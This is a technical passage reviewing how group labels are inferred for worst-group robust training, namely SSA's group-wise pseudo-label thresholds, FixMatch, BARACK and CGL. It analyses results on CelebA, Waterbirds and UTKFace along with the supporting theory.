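$$\ell_{\text{sup}}(x, a) = -\log \hat p(a \mid x)$$

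On unannotated samples, the predictor's own most probable attribute $\hat a(x)$ replaces the annotation. The loss is zero unless the predicted probability reaches the confidence threshold $\tau$:

$$\ell_{\text{unsup}}(x) = \mathbf 1\{\hat p(\hat a(x) \mid x) \ge \tau\} \cdot \big(-\log \hat p(\hat a(x) \mid x)\big)$$

The total loss adds the two averages:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_L^\circ}[\ell_{\text{sup}}] + \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_U^\circ}[\ell_{\text{unsup}}]$$

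(In the formula that Nam and colleagues print, the second average also runs over the annotated set. This must be a misprint, because their text applies the second loss to unannotated samples.)

Suppose the threshold is 0.95. A photograph that the predictor labels male with probability 0.90 has no effect on training. A photograph labeled male with probability 0.97 has a loss of 0.03, and the next update pushes the probability closer to 1, whether or not the photograph shows a man.

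A confident pseudo-label has only a small effect on the model. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the score of the predicted attribute has size $1 - \hat p$, or 0.03 in this example. If the photograph were annotated and the prediction wrong, the gradient would have size 0.97, about thirty times as large. But the smallest CelebA experiment has 108,513 unannotated training photographs and only 494 annotated ones, so SSA draws batches of equal size from the two sets. With batches of 64 and 45,000 training steps, each annotated photograph is used about 5,800 times and each unannotated one about 27 times.

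### Why a single threshold favors the majority

CelebA has 16.5 blond women for every blond man. Because the predictor can detect hair color in the image, this imbalance also makes a confidence threshold of 0.95 much harder to reach for blond men. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a well-calibrated predictor reaches these odds for "man" only if the image is at least $19 \times 16.5 \approx 314$ times as likely for a blond man as for a blond woman. It reaches them for "woman" if the image is just $19 / 16.5 \approx 1.15$ times as likely for a blond woman as for a blond man. Most blond women would therefore pass the threshold, but only the most clear-cut blond men would.

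Real predictors won't follow this calculation exactly. Wu, Pang and Huang (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Long-tailed Weights Model the Utility of Pseudo-labels for Semi-supervised Learning* that deep networks trained on few labels are often overconfident, so their confidence is an unreliable sign of whether a pseudo-label is correct. An overconfident predictor lets both more blond men and more incorrect pseudo-labels past the confidence threshold.

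Training then widens the gap between groups. Accepted samples enter the loss and make the predictor more confident about similar samples, which then pass the threshold too. Nam and colleagues argue that this happens faster for majority groups because they receive more frequent updates. The pseudo-labels can therefore end up more imbalanced than the data.

### A separate threshold for each group

SSA's remedy is to accept about the same number of samples from every group. It keeps 0.95 for the smallest group and adjusts the other thresholds to match:

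1. Find the group $g_{\min}$ with the fewest samples in $\mathcal D_L^\circ$.
2. Accept every unannotated sample that the predictor assigns to $g_{\min}$ with a confidence of at least 0.95. This number plus the group's annotated samples is the cap.
3. For each other group, subtract its annotated samples from the cap, and accept that many of its most confident predicted members. The confidence of the last one accepted is the group's threshold.
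4. Recompute the thresholds as the predictions change during training.

Let $m_g$ be the number of annotated training samples in group $g$, and $A_g(\tau)$ the number of unannotated samples assigned to it with a confidence of at least $\tau$. If $C$ is the cap, then $\tau_g$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$A_g(\tau_g) \le C - m_g, \qquad C = m_{g_{\min}} + A_{g_{\min}}(0.95)$$

Each group has its own confidence threshold, so a single attribute can have more than one. For example, labeling a person "male" can require much higher confidence if the person is non-blond than if they are blond.

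The pseudocode updates the thresholds at every step. An exact update requires new predictions for all unannotated samples, which takes a lot of computation with a large network. Critical Data's *SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute) Detector*, a software implementation of the method, updates them every 200 steps by default.

The formula has a consequence at the start of training that the paper doesn't discuss. With four annotated blond men, the cap starts near 4, but non-blond women already have 213 annotated samples, so no threshold can satisfy the inequality for them. Presumably SSA then accepts no pseudo-labels for non-blond women until the predictor has confidently assigned at least 209 photographs to the blond men. At first, the predictor would learn almost entirely from annotations and from photographs it labels as blond men.

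SSA chooses $g_{\min}$ from the annotated samples, not from the training data. This works on CelebA, where the two have similar group proportions. The Waterbirds validation split is balanced within each class, so one can't tell from the annotations that waterbirds on land are the rarer group in training. If the rule picked waterbirds on water as $g_{\min}$, the cap could be in the hundreds. The roughly 37 waterbirds on land in $\mathcal D_U^\circ$ would be too few to reach it, and SSA would accept every sample assigned to that group, however low its confidence.

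### What the thresholds accept on CelebA

Nam and colleagues counted the accepted photographs in their smallest CelebA experiment, which uses 5% of the validation split as the group-labeled set. They took the counts when the predictor's lowest group recall peaked.

| Photographs | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Total | Share of blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
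| Annotated, for training | 213 | 206 | 71 | 4 | 494 | 0.81% |
| Unannotated, for training | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 | 108,513 | 0.83% |
| Accepted with a fixed threshold | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 | 105,154 | 0.68% |
| Accepted with group-wise thresholds | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 | 2,426 | 29.5% |

The first two rows count true groups. The other two evidently count predicted groups, since the fixed threshold accepts more samples as "blond women" than there are blond women in the data.

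The fixed threshold accepts 97% of the photographs and rejects only 90 of the 16,146 that show blond people, so the predictor also trained on many of its own errors. With a fixed threshold, it recognized 67.8% of blond men. If recall was about the same on these photographs, it mistook about 290 of the 906 blond men for women. Even if all 90 rejected photographs were among those 290, about 200 blond men entered training labeled as women, compared with four annotated correctly.

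Group-wise thresholds accept almost the same number of blond men, 716 instead of 712, and the four extra may be the annotated ones. Their share of the accepted photographs rises from 0.68% to 29.5% because SSA discards more than 98% of those accepted from the other groups. Adding the annotated samples gives each group about 710 to 750 training examples.

SSA keeps the easiest photographs and discards others that could have helped the predictor learn about the variety of faces in the large groups. About 32,900 photographs of apparent non-blond women had a confidence above 0.95, and SSA trained on the 501 with the highest confidence.

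Equal numbers also don't give the groups equal influence, although Nam and colleagues want each group to contribute evenly to the updates. The gradient is proportional to $1 - \hat p$, so if a woman were accepted at a confidence of 0.999 and a blond man at 0.96, she would have a fortieth of his effect. The most confident members of the large groups will generally have the smallest gradients, so pseudo-labeled blond men probably have more influence on training than the other three groups.

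If SSA draws its unannotated batches at random, as the pseudocode suggests, the group-wise thresholds also make the unsupervised loss much weaker relative to the loss on annotated samples. About 62 of the 64 photographs in a batch pass the fixed threshold, but only one or two pass the group-wise thresholds. Separating this effect from the effect of balance would require training a predictor on 2,400 pseudo-labels in their natural proportions, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

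### The effect on recall

The next table shows how well the predictor recognized the attribute in each group, with and without pseudo-labels.

| Annotated photographs | Pseudo-labels used in training | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the validation split | None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 70.4% |
| | Fixed threshold | 94.2% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 76.4% |
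| | Group-wise thresholds | 89.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 83.6% |
| 5% of the validation split | None | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| | Fixed threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| | Group-wise thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

With 18 annotated blond men, half of them used for training, a fixed threshold improved recall on every group. With only eight annotated, it improved recall on the three larger groups but not on blond men. Their recall fell from 68.7% to 67.8%, a difference of about 12 of the 1,387 blond men in the training set, so the safest conclusion is that the pseudo-labels didn't help this group.

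Group-wise thresholds raised recall on blond men by a further 7 to 8 points in both experiments, but lowered it on every other group compared with the fixed threshold. Recall on both groups of women fell below the level reached without pseudo-labels, while recall on non-blond men stayed above it.

These losses affect many more photographs than the gain does. Based on the recalls with 5% of the validation split, the fixed threshold produces about 10,300 wrong gender labels in the full training set, and group-wise thresholds produce about 20,300. Group-wise thresholds therefore recover about 110 more blond men but add about 10,000 errors elsewhere. Most of these errors are in the two non-blond groups, which are large and nearly equal in size, but about 1,300 are blond women labeled as men, which lowers the precision of the blond-male pseudo-group.

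Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the second stage, where SSA gives every photograph its most probable label regardless of confidence. Nam and colleagues compare the two kinds of threshold only by recall, so their experiments don't show how much of SSA's final worst-group accuracy comes from the group-wise thresholds.

### Self-confirmation and held-out folds

Training a predictor on its own incorrect predictions makes it more confident in them. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias, defined as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The paper studies it on ordinary class labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labeling with 4,000 labeled images had an error rate of 11.4%.

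Their first remedy is mixup, which trains the network on weighted averages of two images and the same averages of their labels. This discourages extreme confidence, and it reduced the error to 7.2%. With only 500 labeled images, however, the error was still 32.1%. A typical batch of 100 then contained one labeled image, so pseudo-labels almost completely determined the updates. Arazo and colleagues therefore also set a minimum number of labeled images per batch. SSA's equally large batches have a similar effect.

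*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise finds that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become fewer. Its experiments also show that adding pseudo-labels from another source, such as clustering, helps most early in training, before the network has learned from many of its own errors. The CelebA results fit the first finding, since the fixed threshold helped blond men with 18 annotations but not with eight.

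SSA adds a safeguard of its own by never letting a network label photographs that it has trained on:

1. Split the group-unlabeled set into $K$ equal parts, or folds. Nam and colleagues use $K = 3$.
2. Hold back one fold. Train a predictor on the annotated training half and the remaining folds, using the two losses above.
3. Use this predictor to label the fold that was held back.
4. Start again with a new predictor and another fold, until every sample has a label.

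Suppose a predictor classifies a blond man as a woman with a confidence of 0.96. If his photograph is in its training data, each update raises this confidence, and the network may eventually memorize the wrong label. A predictor that has never trained on the photograph has to classify it using what it learned from other photographs.

The following figures compare the three-fold procedure with a single predictor that trains on all the unannotated data and then labels it. Both use group-wise thresholds.

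| Dataset and annotations | Minority group | Recall, single predictor | Recall, three folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 10% of validation split | Blond men | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| CelebA, 5% of validation split | Blond men | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| Waterbirds, 10% of validation split | Waterbirds on land | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| | Landbirds on water | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Waterbirds, 5% of validation split | Waterbirds on land | 91.1% | 91.1% |
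| | Landbirds on water | 94.6% | 94.6% |

On CelebA, the folds add 7.3 and 4.0 points, or about 100 and 55 blond men. On Waterbirds, they make almost no difference. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so the increase from 92.9% to 94.6% represents one bird. Even without the folds, the predictor recognizes the background in most of these images, so self-confirmation can do less damage.

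The folds and the group-wise thresholds seem to work best together. With 10% of the CelebA validation split, the group-wise thresholds without folds gave 76.3% recall on blond men, the fixed threshold with folds gave 76.4%, and the group-wise thresholds with folds gave 83.6%. Nam and colleagues write that the folds also improved the final classifier's worst-group accuracy, but they give figures only for the predictor.

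Splitting the data into folds can't remove an error that all three networks share. The networks learn from the same four annotated blond men and from unannotated data with the same correlation between hair color and gender. If they all treat blond hair as a sign of a woman, they will all make the same mistake on the folds they label.

They also multiply the time the first stage takes. On one graphics card, the three CelebA predictors took two hours each, adding six hours to the 12 that Group DRO took. On Waterbirds, the first stage took nine hours and Group DRO only 2.3.

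### Consistency between two views of an image

In SSA's unsupervised loss, the prediction and the pseudo-label come from the same image, so the loss can only make the predictor surer of what it already predicts. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, take the pseudo-label from one altered copy of an image and train on another. The weakly altered copy $\alpha(x)$ is flipped at random or shifted by up to 12.5%. The strongly altered copy $\mathcal A(x)$ has heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch. For an unlabeled image $x$, the loss is

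$$\ell_u(x) = \mathbf 1\{\max_a \hat p(a \mid \alpha(x)) \ge \tau\} \cdot \big(-\log \hat p(\hat a \mid \mathcal A(x))\big), \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \hat p(a \mid \alpha(x))$$

Suppose the network recognizes an airplane in the weakly altered copy with a confidence of 0.97, but gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.40 in the strongly altered copy, where the patch hides a wing. The loss is then $-\log 0.40 = 0.92$, compared with 0.03 if the network trained on the weakly altered copy. To reduce the loss, the network has to recognize airplanes by features that survive the distortion, so it learns something from an image that it could already classify.

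With 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images, Sohn and colleagues measured an error rate of 49.8% for plain pseudo-labeling and 5.1% for FixMatch. The difference between the two copies evidently matters a great deal, because when they replaced the strong alteration with a weak one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

SSA takes its threshold of 0.95 from these experiments. Of the values Sohn and colleagues tried, 0.95 gave the lowest error. Raising it to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm, but much lower values reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than the quantity. These results come from a single set of 250 labels with equally common classes, where a strict threshold doesn't systematically exclude a small group, so they only weakly support using 0.95 on data like CelebA.

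FixMatch is also sensitive to which images have labels. With one labeled image per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% over four random choices of images, with several training runs for each. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images, but the network learned nothing with the least typical. This suggests that a group predictor with four annotated blond men could perform poorly if those four photographs are unusual, which random selection does not prevent.

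### BARACK with semi-supervised learning

BARACK-SSL trains the group predictor with FixMatch, still with the class as an input, and leaves the second stage unchanged. Sohoni and colleagues otherwise kept FixMatch's default settings and used the network from the end of training, so the first stage needed no validation samples.

They tested it on U-CIFAR10 with eight annotated images in each of the ten groups, or 80 in total for training. The results for 32 annotations per group show how much the unannotated images are worth:

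| First stage | Annotations per group | Lowest group recall | Final worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated images only | 8 | 42.9% | 90.4% |
| FixMatch | 8 | 83.7% | 94.0% |
| Annotated images only | 32 | 67.9% | 94.5% |
| None (Group DRO, all labels) | – | – | 97.0% |

With eight annotations per group, FixMatch nearly doubled the lowest recall and raised final worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points. The final result roughly matched that of the basic version with four times as many annotations.

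However, FixMatch with eight annotations produced no better a final classifier than the basic version with 32, even though its lowest recall was almost 16 points higher. The basic version's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which could hide a small advantage for FixMatch, but hardly one in proportion to the difference in recall.

Sohoni and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and its setup favored FixMatch, which does especially well on CIFAR-10 and has default settings developed partly on that dataset. Nine of the ten groups have about 4,000 training images each, so a fixed threshold puts only the airplane group, with 204 images, at an obvious disadvantage. U-CIFAR10 also has no spurious attribute like the background in Waterbirds. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether FixMatch would find blond men in CelebA, where hair color can lead the predictor to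 the wrong gender.

The alterations also have to leave the group recognizable. An airplane is still recognizable when distorted, but strong changes in color could make a lake look like a meadow. The network would then train on the pseudo-label "water" for an image that no longer seems to show water. Inferring backgrounds may therefore require different alterations from inferring object types.

The theoretical bounds on BARACK's excess worst-group loss also give a reason to expect an improvement. With $m$ annotated samples, $n$ samples in total and a smallest group that makes up a share $q$ of the data, the bounds grow at these rates, apart from logarithmic factors:

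$$\text{annotations only: } \frac{1}{q\sqrt m} \qquad\qquad \text{semi-supervised: } \frac{1}{q\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{qm}$$

For $m = 80$ and $n = 36{,}133$, the factors multiplying $1/q$ are 0.112 and 0.018. Their ratio of about six is only a rough indication because the bounds hide unknown constants. The semi-supervised bound also needs strong assumptions. Some predictor in the chosen family must identify every group perfectly, $m$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt n$, and the predictor's confident answers must stay nearly the same when the image is altered. The last assumption fails if the alterations remove the attribute.

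### Methods designed for rare classes

The difficulties with blond men resemble a well-known problem in ordinary semi-supervised learning, where the labels are classes and some classes are rare. Nam and colleagues also tested their thresholds on this problem by giving CIFAR-10 classes very different numbers of labeled images. They compared the thresholds with FixMatch and with DARP and CReST, the two correction methods that had helped little with spurious attributes. The table gives the average recall over the ten classes.

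| Labeled images in largest / smallest class | FixMatch | DARP | CReST | SSA's thresholds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 5 | 65.6% | 75.6% | 77.4% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
| 100 / 2 | 56.4% | 72.3% | 67.4% | 83.8% | 93.6% |

The gain is large, but the unlabeled images in this experiment were equally divided among the classes. A rule that accepts the same number of pseudo-labels from each class matches that balance, and the unlabeled set contains thousands of images of each class that is rare in the labeled set. In CelebA, the unannotated data are as imbalanced as the annotated data. The experiment shows that the thresholds can correct for a skewed labeled set, but not that they would do as well when the rare class is also rare in the unlabeled data.

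Other methods assume certain proportions, which a developer should check before using them on groups. Arazo and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average prediction toward equal class shares. Distribution alignment, an extension of FixMatch, pulls it toward the shares in the labeled set. Within the blond class of CelebA, the penalty would push the predictor toward labeling half the photographs male, when only 5.7% show men. Distribution alignment would do the same if the developer had annotated equal numbers of blond men and women, as in the BARACK experiments.

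Recent work on rare classes includes *SeMi* (2025), *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) and *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025). These methods address class labels, and it is unclear whether any would improve a group predictor.

*When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026), on labeling individual pixels in images, makes a criticism that also applies to SSA. It notes that fixed thresholds remove a disproportionate share of the rare classes, but it also warns about adapting each class's threshold to the network's own predictions. The network may predict a class more often because it has learned to recognize the class or because it now overpredicts it. It is impossible to tell which from the predictions alone, so adapting the thresholds to them can reinforce confirmation bias.

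In SSA, the number of samples confidently assigned to the smallest group sets the cap for all groups. If the predictor confidently misclassified 2,000 blond women as men, SSA would accept them all and raise the cap for the other groups. The annotations provide a rough check for such errors. In the CelebA experiment, 4 of the 75 annotated blond people in the training half were men. At that rate, about 860 of the 16,146 unannotated blond photographs would show men. The predictor accepted 712, which is consistent with this estimate. However, because the estimate is based on only four men, its 95% interval runs from roughly 240 to 2,100, so the check would reveal only a gross excess.

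*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) comes closer to the setting of group-robust training by studying a strong model that learns from a weaker model's pseudo-labels when one group is rare. In its analysis, the strong model always improves on the weak one if it has enough pseudo-labels and the minority has the same share in the labeled and unlabeled data. The gain shrinks as the squared difference between these shares grows. This could be a reason not to combine balanced annotations with naturally imbalanced unannotated data. However, the result may not carry over, because the pseudo-labels are class labels rather than group labels, and balanced annotations did help BARACK's group predictor find minority samples.

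*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) infers missing group labels with a simpler method that has no confidence threshold. The paper compresses a training set into a few synthetic images while trying to treat groups equally. It keeps between 5% and 75% of the group labels, clusters the samples, and gives each cluster the most common group among its annotated members. This preserved a meaningful part of the fairness gain, though less on the two more complex datasets. However, a majority vote can mislabel minority groups. If blond men are spread over clusters in which most annotated people are women, every unannotated blond man is labeled "woman".

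## Labeling the samples on which the group predictor is unsure

A confidence threshold can select the samples on which the group predictor trains, or it can determine the labels that go into the final training. SSA uses thresholds only to select the predictor's training samples. Nam and colleagues then give every photograph its most probable attribute, however low the confidence, so that Group DRO can use the whole training set. A blond person with a 49% predicted probability of being a man gets the label "woman", just like one with a probability of 1%. BARACK's experiments also use the most probable label.

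### How most-probable labels undercount the minority

Suppose the predictor gives each of 100 blond people a 30% probability of being a man, and these probabilities are correct. About 30 of the 100 are men, but the most probable label is "woman" for all of them. Drawing each label at random with the predicted probabilities would produce about 30 men. A developer could also ignore the image and draw labels in the proportions of the class, which for blond people in CelebA means 5.7% men. The expected results are:

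| How the 100 people get their labels | Labeled as men | Actual men among these | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Random, in the proportions of the class | 6 | 2 | 68 |
| Random, with the predicted probabilities | 30 | 9 | 58 |

Giving each sample its most probable label produces the fewest errors, but every error removes a man from the minority group. Drawing labels from the predicted probabilities instead mislabels 21 men as women and 21 women as men, so each group stays about the right size.

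The undercount mainly affects small groups, because the rarity of a group lowers the probability for each of its members.

### Random labels below a threshold

CGL, the method of Jung and colleagues, keeps the most probable label only if the predictor is confident:

1. Use 80% of the annotated samples for training and hold out the other 20%.
2. Train a network to predict the group from the image, without the class as an input.
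3. On the held-out samples, find the confidence threshold $\tau$ that best separates correct predictions from wrong ones.
4. Give each unannotated sample its most probable group if the confidence is above $\tau$. Otherwise draw a group at random from $P(a \mid y)$, the shares of the groups among annotated samples of the same class.

The third step counts a threshold as successful on a sample if it accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one:

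$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_\tau \Big( \#\{\hat p_{\max} > \tau,\ \text{correct}\} + \#\{\hat p_{\max} \le \tau,\ \text{wrong}\} \Big)$$

Here $\hat p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most probable group. Suppose there are four groups, and the predictor is wrong on held-out faces with confidences of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.80 but correct on those with 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95. A threshold succeeds on a face if it accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. Accepting everything succeeds on three of the six faces, a threshold of 0.9 on four, and a threshold of 0.5 on five, so CGL would choose 0.5.

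The paper doesn't discuss one consequence of this rule. If the predictor is well calibrated, a prediction with confidence $c$ is correct with probability $c$. Accepting it is right with probability $c$ and rejecting it is right with probability $1 - c$, so the best threshold is 0.5. With two groups, the confidence is never below 0.5, so CGL would accept every prediction and give the same labels as ordinary pseudo-labeling. On two-group data, it assigns random labels only where the predictor is wrong more than half the time on the held-out samples, whether by chance or because of a systematic error.

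### The argument for random labels

Jung and colleagues support CGL with two propositions about the gap in accuracy between groups. Proposition 1 assumes two groups, 0 and 1, and known true probabilities. Let $p = P(A{=}1 \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a sample belongs to group 1, and $\pi = P(A{=}1 \mid y)$ the share of group 1 in the class. If the classifier is correct on the sample, its contribution to the gap is

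$$\Delta(x,y) = P(x \mid A{=}1, y) - P(x \mid A{=}0, y) = P(x \mid y)\,\frac{p - \pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

An image that is no more typical of one group than of the other has $p = \pi$ and contributes nothing. A random label drawn with probability $\pi$ sets the contribution of every sample to zero, while a most-probable label treats $p$ as 1 (or as 0 if $p$ is below 0.5). For $p \ge 0.5$, the two errors are

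$$\text{most probable: } P(x \mid y)\,\frac{1-p}{\pi(1-\pi)} \qquad\qquad \text{random: } P(x \mid y)\,\frac{|p-\pi|}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The random label has a smaller error than the predicted label when $p < (1+\pi)/2$, where $p$ is the predictor's confidence and $\pi$ is the predicted group's share of the class. This is the threshold in the paper's proof. Among blond people in CelebA, random labels are better below a confidence of 53% for predicted men and below 97% for predicted women. CGL uses one threshold for all groups and classes, and it doesn't use this formula to search for that threshold.

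The proposition has other limits. It compares errors sample by sample, and Jung and colleagues note that a smaller error on each sample is not equivalent to a smaller error in the overall gap. The proof also keeps the true group shares in the denominators, although assigning each sample its most probable label can change those shares, as in the example of the 100 people. If the true probabilities were known, labels drawn from them would give the correct contribution on average, which neither of the compared options does. Random labels in the proportions of the class make more sense when the probabilities are unreliable, but the proposition doesn't cover that case.

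By Proposition 2, the uncertain samples have no effect on the fairness constraint if their group labels are drawn at random in the group proportions of their class. They then make up the same fraction of every group, so they affect each group's accuracy equally, and the effect cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another. The ordinary loss still uses their class labels. In practice, fairness methods minimize an approximation of the accuracy gap, so the cancellation is only approximate.

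### CGL's experiments

Jung and colleagues tested CGL on three main datasets. On UTKFace, the task is to classify faces into three age ranges, and the groups are four ethnicities. On CelebA, they again used hair color and gender. COMPAS contains records of about 5,000 criminal defendants, where the class is whether the person reoffended and the groups are Caucasian and non-Caucasian.

They combined CGL with three fairness methods. MFD and FairHSIC penalize features that differ between groups, and LBC gives samples different weights. For each method, they chose the setting with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of ordinary accuracy (90% on COMPAS). The table shows the largest accuracy gap between groups in any class, in percentage points, with the smallest share of annotated samples they tried:

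| Dataset and share annotated | Fairness method | Annotated samples only | All random | All most probable | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 10% | MFD | 36.0 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 27.3 |
| | FairHSIC | 42.0 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| | LBC | 42.5 | 40.8 | 36.5 | 34.0 |
| CelebA, 1% | MFD | 15.6 | 31.7 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| | FairHSIC | 24.7 | 34.2 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| | LBC | 35.0 | 49.4 | 19.2 | 16.4 |
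| COMPAS, 10% | MFD | 7.2 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| | FairHSIC | 9.4 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 14.4 |

CGL had a smaller gap than most-probable labels in seven of the eight rows, but the difference was large only for MFD on UTKFace. The gap there fell by 8.5 points, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 4.5 over four runs, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.2%. The other differences are at most three points, and most are within the variation between runs. The largest gain came on the dataset with four groups, which fits the analysis of the threshold search.

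On COMPAS, training on the annotated samples alone gave the smallest gaps, but with FairHSIC it also reduced accuracy to 59.0%, compared with 63.6% for CGL. The researchers also tried adversarial debiasing on COMPAS, with inconsistent results. With 25% of the samples annotated, the gap was 18.0 points for CGL and 14.0 for most-probable labels, but with 10% annotated, the gaps were 13.2 and 19.6 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that CGL can be less reliable with methods that are sensitive to wrong group labels.

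A separate experiment varied the threshold $\tau$ on UTKFace, using MFD with 10% of the samples annotated. An intermediate value gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy than either extreme, and the search chose a value close to the best one. The plot's caption reverses the extremes, equating a threshold of 0.25 or less with random labels and a threshold of 1 with most-probable labels. Under the algorithm's rule, a threshold of 1 makes every label random, while a threshold below 0.25 accepts every prediction because the most probable of four groups always has a probability of at least 0.25.

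Discarding the uncertain samples worked less well than giving them random labels. Jung and colleagues tested discarding them with UPS, a semi-supervised method that filters out uncertain predictions. On UTKFace, UPS combined with LBC had low accuracy, especially with few annotations, because it discarded samples whose class labels the classifier could have learned from.

Another experiment used CGL to add data from a second collection, FairFace. The group predictor was trained on all of UTKFace and applied to 73,377 FairFace photographs, and MFD was then trained on both datasets. Compared with training MFD on UTKFace alone, this reduced the largest gap from 25.0 to 19.5 points and raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.4%. The experiment didn't include most-probable labels, which might have produced a similar gain on the larger dataset.

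### What carries over to worst-group accuracy

Less accurate group labels can produce a better classifier. With 10% of UTKFace annotated, the most probable labels were correct for 77.7% of samples and CGL's labels for 75.2%, but the classifier trained with CGL's labels had smaller gaps. A developer who wants high worst-group accuracy therefore shouldn't choose a labeling rule by the overall accuracy of its labels either.

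The evidence that confidence identifies wrong labels is weaker than it looks. Jung and colleagues report that the confidence threshold separated correct predictions from wrong ones with 85.4% accuracy. They don't state how many annotations they used for this figure, and accepting every prediction would have been correct in 77.7% to 87.9% of cases, depending on that number.

The cancellation in Proposition 2 doesn't carry over to Group DRO, because Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, not a difference between groups. Suppose the predictor confidently identifies 900 of CelebA's 1,387 blond men and is unsure about 8,000 blond people, including the other 487 men. Random labels would assign 457 of these people to the men, but only about 28 of them would be men. The pseudo-group "blond men" would grow from 900 to 1,357 people. Its recall would rise only from 65% to 67%, while its precision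 would fall from 100% to 68%. If the average loss were 1.50 on men and 0.30 on women, the pseudo-group's average loss would be 1.12. In this example, it would be better to label all the uncertain people as women.

CGL's results are evidence that the treatment of uncertain samples matters, but not that random labels help Group DRO, since a smaller gap doesn't imply a higher worst-group accuracy.

### Sampling from the predicted probabilities

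Sohoni and colleagues analyze labels drawn with the predicted probabilities, so that a person with a 30% probability of being a man gets that label 30% of the time. Their Lemma 4 states that if the probabilities are correct, each group's expected loss is the same under the sampled labels $\tilde g$ as under the true ones. The proof applies Bayes' rule twice:

$$P(x, y \mid \tilde g = g) = \frac{P(\tilde g = g \mid x, y)\, P(x, y)}{P(\tilde g = g)} = \frac{P(g \mid x, y)\, P(x, y)}{P(g)} = P(x, y \mid g)$$

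The middle step replaces the sampling probability with the true probability, which is equal to it by assumption. The samples assigned to a group then have the same distribution as its true members, so any classifier has the same expected loss on both.

This is true even though only 9 of the 30 people labeled as men in the earlier example are men, because a classifier's loss depends only on the image and the class. If an image has a 30% chance of showing a man and a 70% chance of showing a woman, the classifier's loss on it is the same in either case. A woman can therefore stand in for a man whose image is equally ambiguous.

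Theorem 3 extends this to imperfect probabilities. Suppose that for every image and class, the predicted distribution over groups differs from the true one by at most $r$ in total variation. (With two possible groups, this is simply the difference between the predicted and the true probability of either one.) If $q$ is the share of the smallest group and $n$ the number of samples, the final classifier's worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most

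$$\tilde O\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The proof pairs each sampled label with an imaginary one drawn from the true probabilities, in such a way that the two differ with probability at most $r$. By Lemma 4, the imaginary labels are as good as annotations, so only the cases where the two differ count as errors.

Theorem 1 is the corresponding result for most-probable labels. It has the same form, except that $r$ is the predictor's error rate on each group, which can't reach zero if some images are truly ambiguous. In the example of the 100 people, the most-probable labels are wrong for all 30 men, even though the error in the probabilities is zero. Sohoni and colleagues didn't test this advantage of using probabilities, since all their experiments use the most probable group.

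### When the probabilities are wrong

Theorem 3 guarantees little for a very small group. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, so an error of one percentage point in the probabilities gives $r/q \approx 1.2$, which is large compared with typical losses. For example, if the predictor overstated the probability of "man" by five points for each of the 22,880 blond women, sampling would add about 1,144 women to a group that has only 1,387 true members.

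An overconfident predictor can cause sampling to label too few uncertain people as men. If it gives each of 100 people a 5% probability of being a man when the true value is 30%, sampling labels about 5 of them as men instead of about 30. As the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, sampling gives the same labels as choosing the most probable one, so its advantage disappears. Training a predictor on its own confident pseudo-labels, as SSA does, pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1.

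Balanced annotations distort the probabilities as well, by inflating the predicted probability of "man". If $p_b$ is this prediction and $\pi$ the true share of men in the class, the corrected probability is

$$p = \frac{\pi\, p_b}{\pi\, p_b + (1-\pi)(1-p_b)}$$

With $\pi = 5.7\%$, a prediction of 50% becomes 5.7%, and one of 90% becomes 35%. The formula assumes the predictor is otherwise well calibrated. BARACK's predictor may not be, because Group DRO keeps changing the group weights during training.

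Good calibration is necessary for Lemma 4 but not sufficient. Calibration only requires that about 30% of the people given a 30% probability of being a man are men, while the lemma requires the correct probability for each image. A predictor that ignored the image and gave every blond person a probability of 5.7% would be perfectly calibrated within the class. Yet labels drawn from it would be the same as CGL's random labels, and the pseudo-group "blond men" would have the average loss of all blond people.

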